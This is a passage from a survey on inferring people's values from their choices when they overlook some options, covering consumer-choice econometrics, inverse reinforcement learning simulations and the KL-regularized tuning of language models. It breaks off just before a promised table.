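The first three pairs look absurd, and scientists often reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair that fits must reproduce the person's behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. Each of the first three pairs adds only a few lines to that program, so they are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. A sensible account would also have to specify the person's values and each of their biases and its strength, so it would probably be longer. A learner that preferred short programs would therefore choose one of the absurd pairs.

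The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples such as the difficulty of measuring how irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay. The result about opposite values does not depend on it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Both arguments assume a programming language that can express such changes briefly, as ordinary languages can. Counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem.

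A person's choice can be consistent with opposite aims, depending on what she believes. For example, a poker player, Alice, may call a bet because she wants money and has judged from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may call because she wants to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two aims are exact opposites in this situation, so her call alone doesn't reveal which one she has. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could distinguish them, but that would be evidence about her thinking in addition to her choice.

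### Which assumptions are enough

People do infer each other's values, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behavior is roughly sensible, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough. One method they describe as promising starts from a planner close to softmax and then adjusts it to fit someone with systematic biases. Their result does not contradict that of Manzini and Mariotti, who get a unique answer because they fix the form of the planner in advance by assuming that the person always takes the best option that comes to mind.

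One can also assume a limit on how badly people do by their own standards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give the learner an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. The learner keeps every reward consistent with all the bounds, so adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. They prove that the set can narrow to the rewards that would make ideal behavior the best choice, even if no demonstrator comes close to it.

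For the person who never thinks of C, the method gives a range of possible values for C instead of a confident wrong answer. This person chooses A, worth 1, 73% of the time and B, worth 0, the rest of the time, for an average of 0.73. Always choosing C, worth 2, would be 1.27 better. If the learner allows for a shortfall of up to 1.27, it can infer that C is worth at most 2, but C could still be worth far less than B. If it allows for a shortfall of only 0.5, it will wrongly infer that C is worth at most 1.23.

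A second demonstrator can provide the missing lower limit. Suppose someone with the same values always chooses C, and the learner knows that this person falls short of the best option by at most 0.5. Since A is worth 1, C must be worth at least 0.5. With the looser bound on the first person, the learner now places C between 0.5 and 2, above B. But the bounds and the claim that the two people share values have to come from something other than their choices.

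## Market data on products that buyers never considered

Economists and marketing researchers face this problem when they try to infer what buyers value from what they buy. Their records have some advantages over a household robot's log, because the products form a known list and prices and advertising change often. Researchers have used those changes to estimate both what buyers value and which products they consider. In one experiment, they also controlled which options people saw, so they could check whether the estimates were correct.

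### Why shoppers weigh only a few brands

*An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) collected figures on how many brands people seriously consider. Shoppers typically considered about four shampoos out of more than 30, and two to eight cars out of more than 160.

Hauser and Wernerfelt argued that considering only a few brands can be rational, because each additional brand takes the same effort to consider but adds less benefit than the one before. Suppose each brand's suitability for an occasion varies independently around the same average, with standard deviation σ. Considering two brands instead of one raises the expected value of the best by 0.56σ. A third brand adds 0.28σ, a fourth 0.18σ and a fifth 0.13σ. If the effort of considering each brand is equivalent to losing 0.15σ, the shopper should stop at four.

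On this account, a brand can be missing from the set a shopper considers for two reasons. The shopper may have tried it and found that it was rarely the best choice, as with a Greek wine that suits only Greek dinners. Or the shopper may never have tried it because the expected benefit did not seem worth the effort. The brand's absence is evidence of its value to the shopper only in the first case, since in the second it reflects only what the shopper expected.

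Late brands may lose market share for the second reason. Hauser and Wernerfelt cite an analysis of 129 brands. After allowing for differences in advertising and positioning, it found that the second brand to enter a market had 71% of the first brand's share, and the sixth had 41%. A softmax learner with β = 1 that assumed shoppers considered every brand would estimate the sixth brand's value at about 0.9 below the first's. Hauser and Wernerfelt's model predicts that later brands will have lower shares even if they are equally good, because shoppers who already have several good brands gain little by trying another. But they adjusted the model to fit these figures, and late brands may also be worse in ways the analysis missed.

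They also report an earlier result in which the brands a person considered accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty about the person's choice, and measured preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%. People leave out brands partly because they dislike them, so these figures don't show that attention matters more than value.

### Personal computers

About 200 new personal computers came onto the US market each year in the late 1990s, and few buyers can have known about them all. *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry* (Goeree, 2008) combined quarterly home sales of 723 models from 1996 to 1998 with records of advertising in newspapers, magazines, television and radio, and with a survey of 13,400 people's media habits and recent computer purchases.

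In Goeree's model, each buyer knows of each computer with some probability, independently of the others. That probability depends on how much the maker advertised the computer, whether the buyer uses the media that carried the ads, and how long the computer has been on sale. The buyer then chooses by softmax among the computers they know of, or buys none. Goeree could not sum over every possible set of known computers because there were too many, so she drew a set at random for each simulated buyer, using the estimated probabilities.

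Goeree also estimated a standard model in which every buyer knows every computer. The two models gave very different answers about how much sales would fall if the price of one computer rose by 1%:

| Computer | Every buyer knows every computer | Buyers know only some |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Performa | 28.6% | 8.1% |
| Compaq Presario 4xxx | 29.5% | 3.5% |
| HP Pavilion 4xxx | 35.4% | 5.2% |
| IBM PC 7xx | 20.8% | 3.7% |
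| Packard Bell desktops | 26.3% | 3.3% |

The standard model made buyers look extremely sensitive to price. It implied that the typical markup, the part of the price above production cost, was only 5%, compared with 15% in a model where buyers knew about only some of the computers.

Goeree explains the difference with an example in which three firms sell identical computers, each known to a different third of buyers. Each buyer knows of only one computer and can't switch, so each firm can charge a high price. But under a model that assumes everyone knows all three, the even split in sales implies that buyers are nearly indifferent between the computers and that a small price rise would send them elsewhere.

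Apple's PowerBook G3, a laptop introduced in November 1997, shows how the same error affects estimates of value. Reviewers praised its speed and design, but it sold little, partly because it was on the market for only five months of the period. The standard model attributed the low sales to low unobserved quality. The limited-information model estimated a much higher quality and attributed more of the low sales to lack of awareness. The standard model's error is the one a learner makes about option C in the worked example. However, favorable reviews are only loose evidence of what ordinary buyers would have thought.

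### When advertising changes what people want

Goeree's main estimates depend on the assumption that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how much they want them. Economists look for variables that affect attention but not values because any change in sales they cause must come from attention, which helps separate the two.

A learner's estimate of how much people value a product depends heavily on whether it assumes that ads inform people or make the product more attractive. Suppose 10% of people buy a product, and 20% buy it after a campaign that reaches everyone. If the ads only informed people, then everyone now knows of the product and a fifth of them want it. Only half can have known of it before, and mentioning it to everyone would have doubled its sales. If everyone already knew of the product and the ads made it more attractive, mentioning it would have changed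 nothing. A learner that wrongly assumed the ads only informed people would overestimate how much people had valued the product before the campaign.

Marketing researchers have mostly found that advertising works through awareness and consideration, but it can also change how much buyers value a product. Hauser and Wernerfelt note that ads can add to the value of products that depend on image, such as soft drinks and cosmetics. A detergent ad may also persuade people that clean clothes matter socially.

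Goeree therefore compared the main model with one in which everyone knows every computer and advertising directly makes a computer more attractive. The main model better predicted when firms would advertise computers in groups instead of singly, missing about 3% of cases, compared with 8% for the other model. It also predicted the leading firms' market shares somewhat better when both models used only observed features. Goeree could not formally test one model against the other without further assumptions, and concluded only that the main model fits at least as well. In theory, a single model could include both effects of advertising, but estimating them reliably would require records of which ads each buyer saw.

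### An experiment with known options

Nobody knows which computers each buyer in Goeree's data had heard of, so those sales cannot show whether the correction was right. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, tested a different correction in a laboratory. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among ten goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection of the goods, usually two to seven, at random prices. Afterwards, each student received the item from one of their choices, picked at random, and kept the rest of the money.

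The researchers made five of the goods appear rarely and made every good more likely to appear when its price was high. They then estimated the students' values in three ways. First, they used the goods actually on each screen and treated the result as the true answer. Second, they assumed that students had seen all ten goods every time. Third, they again ignored which goods were on each screen, but estimated each good's chance of appearing along with its value. This third method relied on the asymmetric responses to prices that limited consideration can produce, so it required no variable that affects attention alone.

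| Estimate | Screens known | All ten goods assumed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one dollar on a good's value | −0.173 | −0.054 | −0.196 |
| Value of good 1 (rarely shown) | 0.37 | −1.41 | 1.47 |
| Value of good 5 (rarely shown) | 0.31 | −1.45 | 0.71 |
| Value of good 9 (often shown) | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.56 |

Each good's value is measured relative to good 10 at the same price. Assuming that students considered every good shrank the estimated effect of price to less than a third of its true size. Expensive goods appeared more often and so sold more often, which made students look almost indifferent to price. The same assumption also put the five rarely shown goods at the bottom of the ranking, although four of them were the students' favorites. The correction moved those four to the top.

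A second version of the correction, which relied more explicitly on the asymmetries, gave −0.157 for price and the same top four. Both versions also came close to the true effect of price on a good's chance of appearing (0.137 and 0.133, against 0.15). But the corrected values of the rarely shown goods were imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.5, compared with about 0.07 when the screens were known. A learner that used such a method should be much less certain about options that a person rarely considers.

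This is good evidence that the statistics work when consideration follows the assumed rule. In the experiment it had to, because a computer chose the goods for each screen independently, using the same formula that the correction assumes. The students did not have to think of any goods themselves, and memory may not work the way the computer did.

Assuming full consideration made Goeree's computer buyers look too sensitive to price and the students not sensitive enough. A learner therefore cannot correct its estimates by shifting them all in one direction. It needs information about how consideration relates to the features being valued.

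### Drug insurance for older Americans

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied their method to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program for older people. Their data covered 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, each of whom could choose from about 12 plans. Although people could have saved an average of $286 a year by switching to the cheapest plan, 94% kept the plan they already had.

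People may have kept their plans because switching is a nuisance, or because they never looked at other plans. In the model, a person either keeps last year's plan without looking or "wakes up" and notices some of the others. The chance of waking up depends on features of the current plan, and the chance of noticing another plan depends on that other plan's features.

| Estimate | Full consideration | Limited consideration |
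|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting used to a new plan | $1,224 | $287 |
| Effect on value of $100 more in premiums | −0.43 | −0.63 |
| Effect on value of $100 more in out-of-pocket costs | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Attitude to uncertain costs | Seeks risk | Avoids risk |

According to the corrected estimates, only 15% of people considered any plan other than their own in a given year. The full-consideration model could explain nearly everyone else's inaction only by a dislike of change equivalent to almost three times the average premium of $415.

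The two models also predict different responses to a policy that would move people to the cheapest plan but let them switch back. Everyone would switch back under the full-consideration model, while 96% would stay under the limited-consideration model. Under the limited-consideration model, the policy would do the most good if it moved only people whose savings exceeded the cost of adjusting. No one has tried the policy, so neither prediction has been tested.

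In the corrected results, a plan's out-of-pocket costs and quality rating strongly affect whether a person notices it, but hardly affect the choice among the plans noticed. This is hard to accept as a description of what people value, since someone who notices a plan because it would save them money presumably cares about saving money. The correction may have attributed to noticing some of what is due to people's values, which is the reverse of the usual error.

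Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also used the insurance data to test assumptions about what affects only attention. Earlier researchers had assumed, for example, that age affects whether people pay attention but not which plans they prefer. The data statistically rejected this assumption, but models that made it still gave similar estimates of attention. It is hard to know in advance when a false assumption will ruin the results.

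Their own method also makes assumptions, including that each plan's chance of being noticed depends only on its own features. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) does not specify how people come to consider some options and not others, so its method gives a range of possible answers instead of a single one. In data on car insurance, it found that the deductibles chosen by more than three in four households could be explained only if those households had limited options.

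### How large the bias gets

*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) shows that the size of the error depends on π, which is defined for each choice as the probability that a person who could choose from all the assumed options would pick one they really considered. A model that assumes too many options leaves out a term equal to the logarithm of π. If the options the person never considered are poor, π is close to one and the error is small. In the worked example with A, B and C, the option never considered is the best one and π is only about a third.

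They simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices among at most five options. The true effect of an option's quality on its value was 2 for everyone. They then estimated this effect on the assumption that everyone had all five options:

| Who lacked options | Estimated effect (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| 10% of people lacked one option, chosen at random | 1.78 |
| 50% lacked one option, chosen at random | 1.28 |
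| 30% lacked three options, chosen at random | 0.86 |
| 10% lacked their best option, which was slightly better than the next | 1.65 |
| 10% lacked their best option, which was much better than the next | 1.26 |

Hiding a much better option from a tenth of the people did about as much damage as hiding a random option from half of them. The greatest risk to a learner therefore comes from rare cases in which a person overlooks an excellent option.

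Letting tastes vary across people did not solve the problem. In the last case in the table, a model with varying tastes estimated the average effect almost exactly. But it also estimated a standard deviation of about 0.9 in tastes, although the simulated people all had identical tastes. A learner with many users could likewise infer that their values differ when they have only thought of different options.

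Crawford and colleagues divide the remedies into two families. The first sums over the possible sets of options a person considered, as Goeree does. It can estimate attention as well as values, but it needs a model of consideration, and every additional option doubles the number of possible sets. The second compares only options that the person almost certainly considered, such as everything they have bought before. In the simulations with one random option missing, assuming full consideration gave errors of 11% to 36%, and this approach cut them to about 1% or less. However, it does not estimate attention, and it cannot value a product that a person has never bought.

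Researchers are still refining the second family of methods. Crawford and colleagues' *Correction* (2022) added a symmetry condition to one of their estimators, because the original could give wrong estimates even with unlimited data. Guevara, in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, objected that the survey had also used an older mathematical result imprecisely. The 2026 method that treats a person's past choices as their considered options also belongs to this family.

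Most of these methods assume that whether a person considers a product may depend on its observed features, but not on that person's private liking for it. The experiments on dinners and months cast doubt on this assumption. If people think first of what they enjoy, the options they consider already reflect the tastes the researcher is trying to estimate.

### From shops to everyday actions

Even if that problem were solved, market methods would be hard to apply to everyday behavior. Goeree could start from a list of every computer on sale, and the insurance study could start from a list of every plan. There is no list of everything a person could do on a free afternoon or when a friend is in trouble. A model can estimate the chance that a buyer has noticed a given product, but it cannot estimate the chance that someone has considered an action if the model's designers did not think of that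 action themselves.

Everyday actions also rarely have prices that change while the action stays the same. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl needed such price changes to detect inattention. A robot that watches someone cook may see ingredient prices change, but it will rarely see anything similar when someone apologizes to a neighbor or asks for help.

The comparison is even weaker for moral choices. Shoppers rarely overlook a laptop because buying it would be wrong, but the studies of hurried judgments suggest that people may exclude some acts for that reason. Sellers also pay to get their products noticed, and it is hard to imagine an equivalent that would bring a forbidden act to mind without changing how people see it. If someone suggests to Josh that he sneak onto the bus, he has a new option to consider, but he may also take the suggestion as a sign that sneaking is more acceptable than he thought.

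## Simulated learners that assume the wrong options

Market researchers rarely know what buyers value, so they can seldom measure the error in their estimates. In a simulation, researchers can choose the person's values and options, give a learner the wrong list of options, and measure how far its estimate of the values is off. Two groups did this in 2020 and gave opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues, who had distinguished the options a person considers from those a robot assumes, suggested that a learner should err toward assuming many options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) argued in *I Know What You Meant* that it should err toward assuming few.

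### Five kinds of mismatch

In Freedman and colleagues' peanut example, a shopper buys a flashy pack and overlooks a plain one that is cheaper and contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and small portions.

They classify such errors by whether the person considered the best option across the two lists, and by how the lists overlap. The last column gives the average harm in their simulations.

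| Class | Did the person consider the best option? | What the learner assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of the considered options | 0.040 |
| A2 | Yes | All the considered options and others | −0.040 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the considered options and others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the considered options and others, including the best | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of the considered options and others, including the best | 2.059 |

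There is no class B1, because a list of only considered options can't contain a best option that the person overlooked. The person in the worked example who never thinks of C belongs to class B2, and so does the peanut shopper if the cheap pack was the better buy.

The simulations used four gridworlds, maps of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. The robot starts in one corner and has 35 moves to reach a goal worth 2 points in the opposite corner. A simulated person picks the best path from the ones they consider. The learner is given the goal's value, but has to infer from that single path how the person feels about lava and each extra move, using the softmax rule and its own list of paths. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew 24 random pairs of lists from a pool of paths that would each be ideal under some reward.

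They compared each misinformed learner with one that knew the right list, using two measures. The first was the difference in certainty, measured by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a learner spreads its belief over possible rewards. A misinformed learner with lower entropy than the well-informed one is overconfident. The second was regret. Each learner plans the path that looks best to it, and regret is how much less the misinformed learner's path earns than the well-informed learner's under the person's true reward. Regret can be negative, because even the well-informed learner has seen only one path and may guess wrong.

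The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list usually made no difference to the path. The average regret comes from a few bad runs. In class B3, the worst run had a regret of 24.7, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal, and accounts for half of the class's average. Because there were only 24 runs and they varied so much, the standard error of the B3 average is about 1.3. The simulations are better evidence that this kind of mismatch can be disastrous than that it usually is.

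### Inferring the opposite of the truth

The worst inferences happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, a person who dislikes both lava and long routes has thought of only two paths, both terrible, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list leaves out the other path but includes several short ones with little lava. The chosen path is the longest on that list and has the most lava, so the learner concludes that the person enjoys lava and long walks.

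This can happen only in class B3. In class B2 the list also includes the options the person rejected, so something on it is worse than the choice (unless the person considered only one option). When Freedman and colleagues gave the learner such a list for the same person, it correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but it still inferred that the person liked long paths.

A learner that assumes people consider everything they could do can still run into class B3. Everyday actions come without a complete list, so the learner's list would probably omit some options that people considered and include some that they overlooked, which is how class B3 arises.

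Freedman and colleagues also built a fifth gridworld around a plausible human habit. The person considers only paths that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the place to finish. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes the person also considered a path that avoids lava entirely but never reaches the goal. The person demonstrates a long route through lava, although the lava-free path would have been better for them. The learner ends up less certain than it should be, and its regret is 0.666, a third of what the goal is worth. This is the closest either group came to studying option generation, but it is a single, hand-designed case.

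### Why the average regret can be zero

Freedman and colleagues also proved that assuming the wrong list sometimes does no harm on average. Suppose a person would pick the same path from list X as from list Y, and that a learner ends up with a path worth 5 if it assumes X and 3 if it assumes Y. If the person considered X, wrongly assuming Y lowers the value of the learner's path by 2. If the person considered Y, wrongly assuming X raises it by 2. When both situations are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

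Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other in this way, so their averages differ only in sign. But the proof doesn't cover a learner that always errs in the same direction. It also requires the person to make the same choice from both lists, and someone who overlooked the best option would make a different choice from a list that included it.

The advice is to assume many options because a longer list makes class B3 less likely and the extra options seemed to help slightly in class A2. The second reason is weak, since an average of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.10 is indistinguishable from no effect.

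### The robot that learned to spill coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey had in mind people with disabilities who teach a robot arm by joystick. A user wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the arm is so hard to control that even the user's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the user could have demonstrated any movement, it infers that the user wanted to spill coffee, because most of the other movements would have spilled less.

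The user's limit is physical, but the learner makes the same mistake as when an option never comes to mind. It treats an option as rejected even though it was never among those the person was choosing from.

Jonnavittula and Losey proved four propositions. The first three assume that β is unlimited, so the person always picks the best option available to them and the learner knows this.

1. A learner that assumes too many options becomes overconfident, and one that assumes too few becomes too cautious. The comparison is with a learner that knows the right list.
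2. At worst, a learner that assumes too many options becomes certain of the wrong reward.
3. At worst, a learner that assumes too few options learns nothing.
4. A learner can't simply wait for people to demonstrate everything they are able to do, because people mostly demonstrate what they like. With two options and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the worse one appears in 50 demonstrations.

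The proofs of the first three turn on elimination. With unlimited β, a learner rules out any reward under which something on its list beats the observed choice. Extra options rule out more rewards, possibly including the true one. Missing options rule out fewer, and the true reward always survives, because the person's choice really was the best of the options they had. (The first proposition also needs the learner to start with all rewards equally credible. If it began with a strong favorite, ruling out that favorite could leave it less certain than before.)

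Their algorithm therefore starts with the demonstrations themselves and adds only alternatives that the user could surely have produced:

- **Noisy:** the same movement with small random changes.
- **Sparse:** a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands.
- **Consistent:** a similar movement in which the commands change less often.

Most of these clumsier movements would spill even more coffee. Compared with them, the user's demonstration looks like an effort to keep the cup upright, so the robot infers that goal even though it has never seen anyone achieve it.

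In four simulated tasks with various finite values of β, the learner that assumed users could do anything was again overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey then asked ten students to teach a real robot arm three tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Their algorithm estimated the intended reward more accurately than either a learner that assumed every movement was possible or one that used only the noisy alternatives. The students also preferred it. But the researchers had designed the tasks so that users fell short of what they wanted, as the algorithm assumes. It would do less well with a user who had deliberately chosen an easy movement.

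### Which error makes a learner overconfident?

The two groups disagree about the learners' confidence as well as the advice. Freedman and colleagues found that learners with too many options (A2 and B2) tended to be underconfident and those with too few (A1) overconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey proved the reverse.

A small version of the coffee example shows how both can be right. Suppose the learner initially thinks the user is equally likely to want to keep the coffee in the cup or to spill it. A movement's value is the share of coffee kept or spilled, depending on which the user wants, and β = 4. The user can make one careful movement or tip the cup over, and demonstrates the careful movement. The table shows how strongly each learner then believes that the user wants to keep the coffee.

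| Coffee spilled by the careful movement | Learner knows the user's two options | Learner also assumes a perfect movement | Learner assumes only the demonstration and one that spills 10 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 73% | 15% | 60% |

When the user spills only a quarter, assuming a perfect movement makes the learner less certain than it should be, as in most of the gridworld runs. When the user spills three quarters, the same assumption leaves the learner 85% sure of the opposite of the truth. The result depends on how much worse the user's best option was than the best one on the learner's list. The last row also shows that a learner can lean toward the opposite of the truth in class B2, even though its list includes the worst option, tipping the cup over.

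In all three rows, the learner that assumes a perfect movement rules out the wish to keep the coffee when β is unlimited, because a user with that wish would have spilled nothing. It also rules out the wish to spill, because tipping the cup over would have served that wish better. If it has a third explanation, such as a wish to leave the cup exactly that full, it becomes certain of that explanation, which is the error described in the second proposition. With finite β, the same evidence only makes the true explanation less credible.

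The gridworld learners saw only one demonstration each. After five identical demonstrations, the 85% figures in the table would rise above 99.9%, toward the right conclusion in the top row and the wrong one in the bottom row. A learner that watches someone for months could therefore become overconfident in a wrong conclusion, even if it was underconfident after one observation.

Assuming too few options can also cause overconfidence when β is finite. Suppose a skilled user carries the cup without spilling, but could also have spilled a quarter of the coffee or all of it. A learner that considers all three options is 97.7% sure that the user wants to keep the coffee. If it leaves out spilling a quarter, it is 98.2% sure, because it has dropped an option nearly as good as the one the user chose. If it leaves out spilling everything, it is only 73% sure. The gridworld lists were random samples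 of paths that were each ideal for someone, so they often contained options nearly as good as the demonstration, whereas the alternatives in the coffee study were mostly worse by design.

Assuming that a person considered few options is easier to justify when the person overlooks excellent ones. The resulting error is usually a gap in what the learner has inferred about the person's values, and an assistant that tracks such gaps can ask about them. But the learner also ignores real rejections, so it would learn nothing about C from the second person in the worked example, who thinks of C every time and detests it.

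### Later work on limited demonstrators

Both papers were early and small, and most of the robotics research that followed has dealt with physical limits and clumsy demonstrations. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, had people control a robot arm through an interface that allowed only some of its movements. Their learner ignores the person's movements and rewards progress toward the place where the demonstrations end. A real arm then finished a task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 when it copied the person. The method works only if the person was heading for the right goal, so it would help if they had overlooked a shortcut but not if they had overlooked a better goal.

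In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) have a robot treat each demonstrated action as if it could have been any action within a set distance, and look for a simple rule that fits. They tested this with 20 human demonstrators. A larger distance gives a simpler rule that may differ more from what people showed, so they recommend small distances for experts and large ones for novices. The method can correct a badly aimed air hockey shot, but it can't find a strategy that is nothing like what the person did.

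In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot request more demonstrations when a feature of the task varied widely between demonstrations, on the assumption that people keep a feature steady if they care about it. That rule could fail when some options never come to mind. Someone who always cooks the same three dishes because they don't think of others would look very consistent, so the robot would not ask for more demonstrations.

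### How much a wrong model of people matters

Other researchers have studied errors in the learner's model of people in general, of which a wrong list of options is one kind. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one is that, when actions vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model predicts and still mislead it badly. But their construction distorts the person's behavior at precisely the actions the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. The optimistic result is a limit on the average error:

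average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how far the model's predicted choice probabilities are from the person's actual ones, and c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behavior depends on the reward. If c is above zero, improving the model lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of short-sighted people and of people with false beliefs about physics. They also found it in data from ten people playing a moon-landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity.

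The guarantee does not cover an option C that never comes to the person's mind if the learner treats C's value as a separate quantity to be learned. Changing C's value would not change what the person does, so c is zero and the formula gives no limit. The guarantee could still apply if the learner estimates C's value from features that C shares with options the person considers.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far people may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the size of the errors by how differently two rewards rank possible behaviors. Getting β wrong is harmless, because if a person's β is twice what the learner assumes, the learner infers values that are twice as large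 but in the same order, a fact that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses. But even a tiny mistake about how much people discount the future can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

These worst cases show that some rewards would be badly misjudged, not that most would. Still, Skalse and Abate count a model as robust only if people never behave in a way that is impossible under it. Softmax gives every option some chance, so a person who never chooses C because it never comes to mind fails that condition. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a related result from the same research. With enough data, a softmax learner is sure to identify the best behavior only if people take the best action more often than any other, and people who overlook that action don't do so.

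Results from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still finding out what they like. A learner that knows only that a person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero can work out which option is best but can't reliably value the others. Someone who never thinks of C doesn't meet even that condition, because their shortfall never shrinks. Kim and colleagues' method relies on limits to how badly each demonstrator does. They proved that softmax and ranking methods can remain wrong by a fixed amount even when the demonstrations are good enough for their method to come arbitrarily close to the truth.

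However, a wrong model does not always distort the inferred values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead with the assumption that they look a limited and varying distance ahead. This raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% in a street-crossing game and from 63% to 72% in a driving game, but the inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard method. Nobody knew what the players valued, so both rewards could be wrong.

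### Omissions that follow a pattern

Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that people's options are not random samples and planned to base later simulations on real human biases. Jonnavittula and Losey based their limits on joysticks, reaction times and how far a simulated person could see. Neither these two groups nor the later studies described here tested options shaped by what is normal or permissible, although Banerjee and colleagues modeled drivers who overlook features of the road.

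A simple calculation suggests that the pattern matters. Suppose a person could break a minor rule in many situations and gain 2 each time, and breaking rules bothers them by 1. With β = 1, someone who always thought of both options would break the rule 73% of the time. The table shows what a softmax learner would infer if it were given the gain and assumed the person always thought of both options.

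| How often each option comes to mind | How often the person breaks the rule | Inferred dislike of rule-breaking (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both options always | 73% | 1.0 |
| Each option half the time, independently (leaving out occasions when neither does) | 58% | 1.7 |
| Obeying always, breaking the rule half the time | 37% | 2.6 |
| Obeying always, breaking the rule a tenth of the time | 7% | 4.5 |

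Random forgetting makes the learner overestimate the person's dislike of rule-breaking, but forgetting the forbidden option in particular makes it overestimate much more. The learner would also apply this overestimate to new situations. It might predict that the person would refuse to run a red light on an empty road to get an injured friend to hospital, when they would do it as soon as someone suggested it.

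## Language models trained on human text and ratings

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from the writing of millions of people and then from people's ratings of the models' answers. Option generation can influence this training only at the stages where people had to think of an answer themselves rather than just judge one.

### Three kinds of training data

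In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. It learns to give each continuation roughly the probability it had in that text, so an idea that rarely occurred to writers gets a low probability. But the text comes from a huge number of writers, so an option that occurs to one person in ten thousand will probably still appear somewhere. People also write about things they rejected, regretted or only imagined, such as the crimes in a novel. The text therefore covers far more options than any one person considers.

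Next, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Writers can only demonstrate answers they think of. Suppose one writer in a hundred thinks of the best reply to a request, and the other 99 would have preferred it to their own if they had seen it. The model will learn to give that reply about 1% of the time. A model that only imitates makes no estimate of value, so it has not yet made a mistake about values. But a learner that infers a reward from the demonstrations, as Wiliński and colleagues did, could assign a low reward to an excellent reply that demonstrators rarely wrote.

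In the third stage, the model produces two answers and a person picks the better one. Both answers are on the screen, so the rater does not have to think of either, and the learner's data include exactly the options the rater chose between. The person in the worked example never thinks of C, but would pick it over A 73% of the time if shown both, and a few dozen such ratings would largely correct the learner's estimate. But ratings provide no direct evidence about answers the model never proposed, so the learner can only estimate their value from similar answers.

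### Why a rare answer can stay rare

Developers typically use the ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then tune the language model to produce answers that score well. They add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is usually the model already trained on demonstrations. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way. The tuning looks for the probabilities P(y) that maximize

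Σ P(y) · r(y) − β · Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / P₀(y)), where the sums run over every possible answer y

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, P₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(y) − β · ln(P(y) / P₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

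This β divides the reward, so a large β means that rewards matter little, whereas the β in softmax choice multiplies value. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it both for rewards based on human ratings and for those from automatic checks of correctness. The formula has the same form as the one for a person who draws options repeatedly from a generator.

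Suppose a model can give only two answers to a request, one ordinary and one excellent, and the excellent one has a reward 2 points higher. The table shows how often the tuned model gives the excellent answer.

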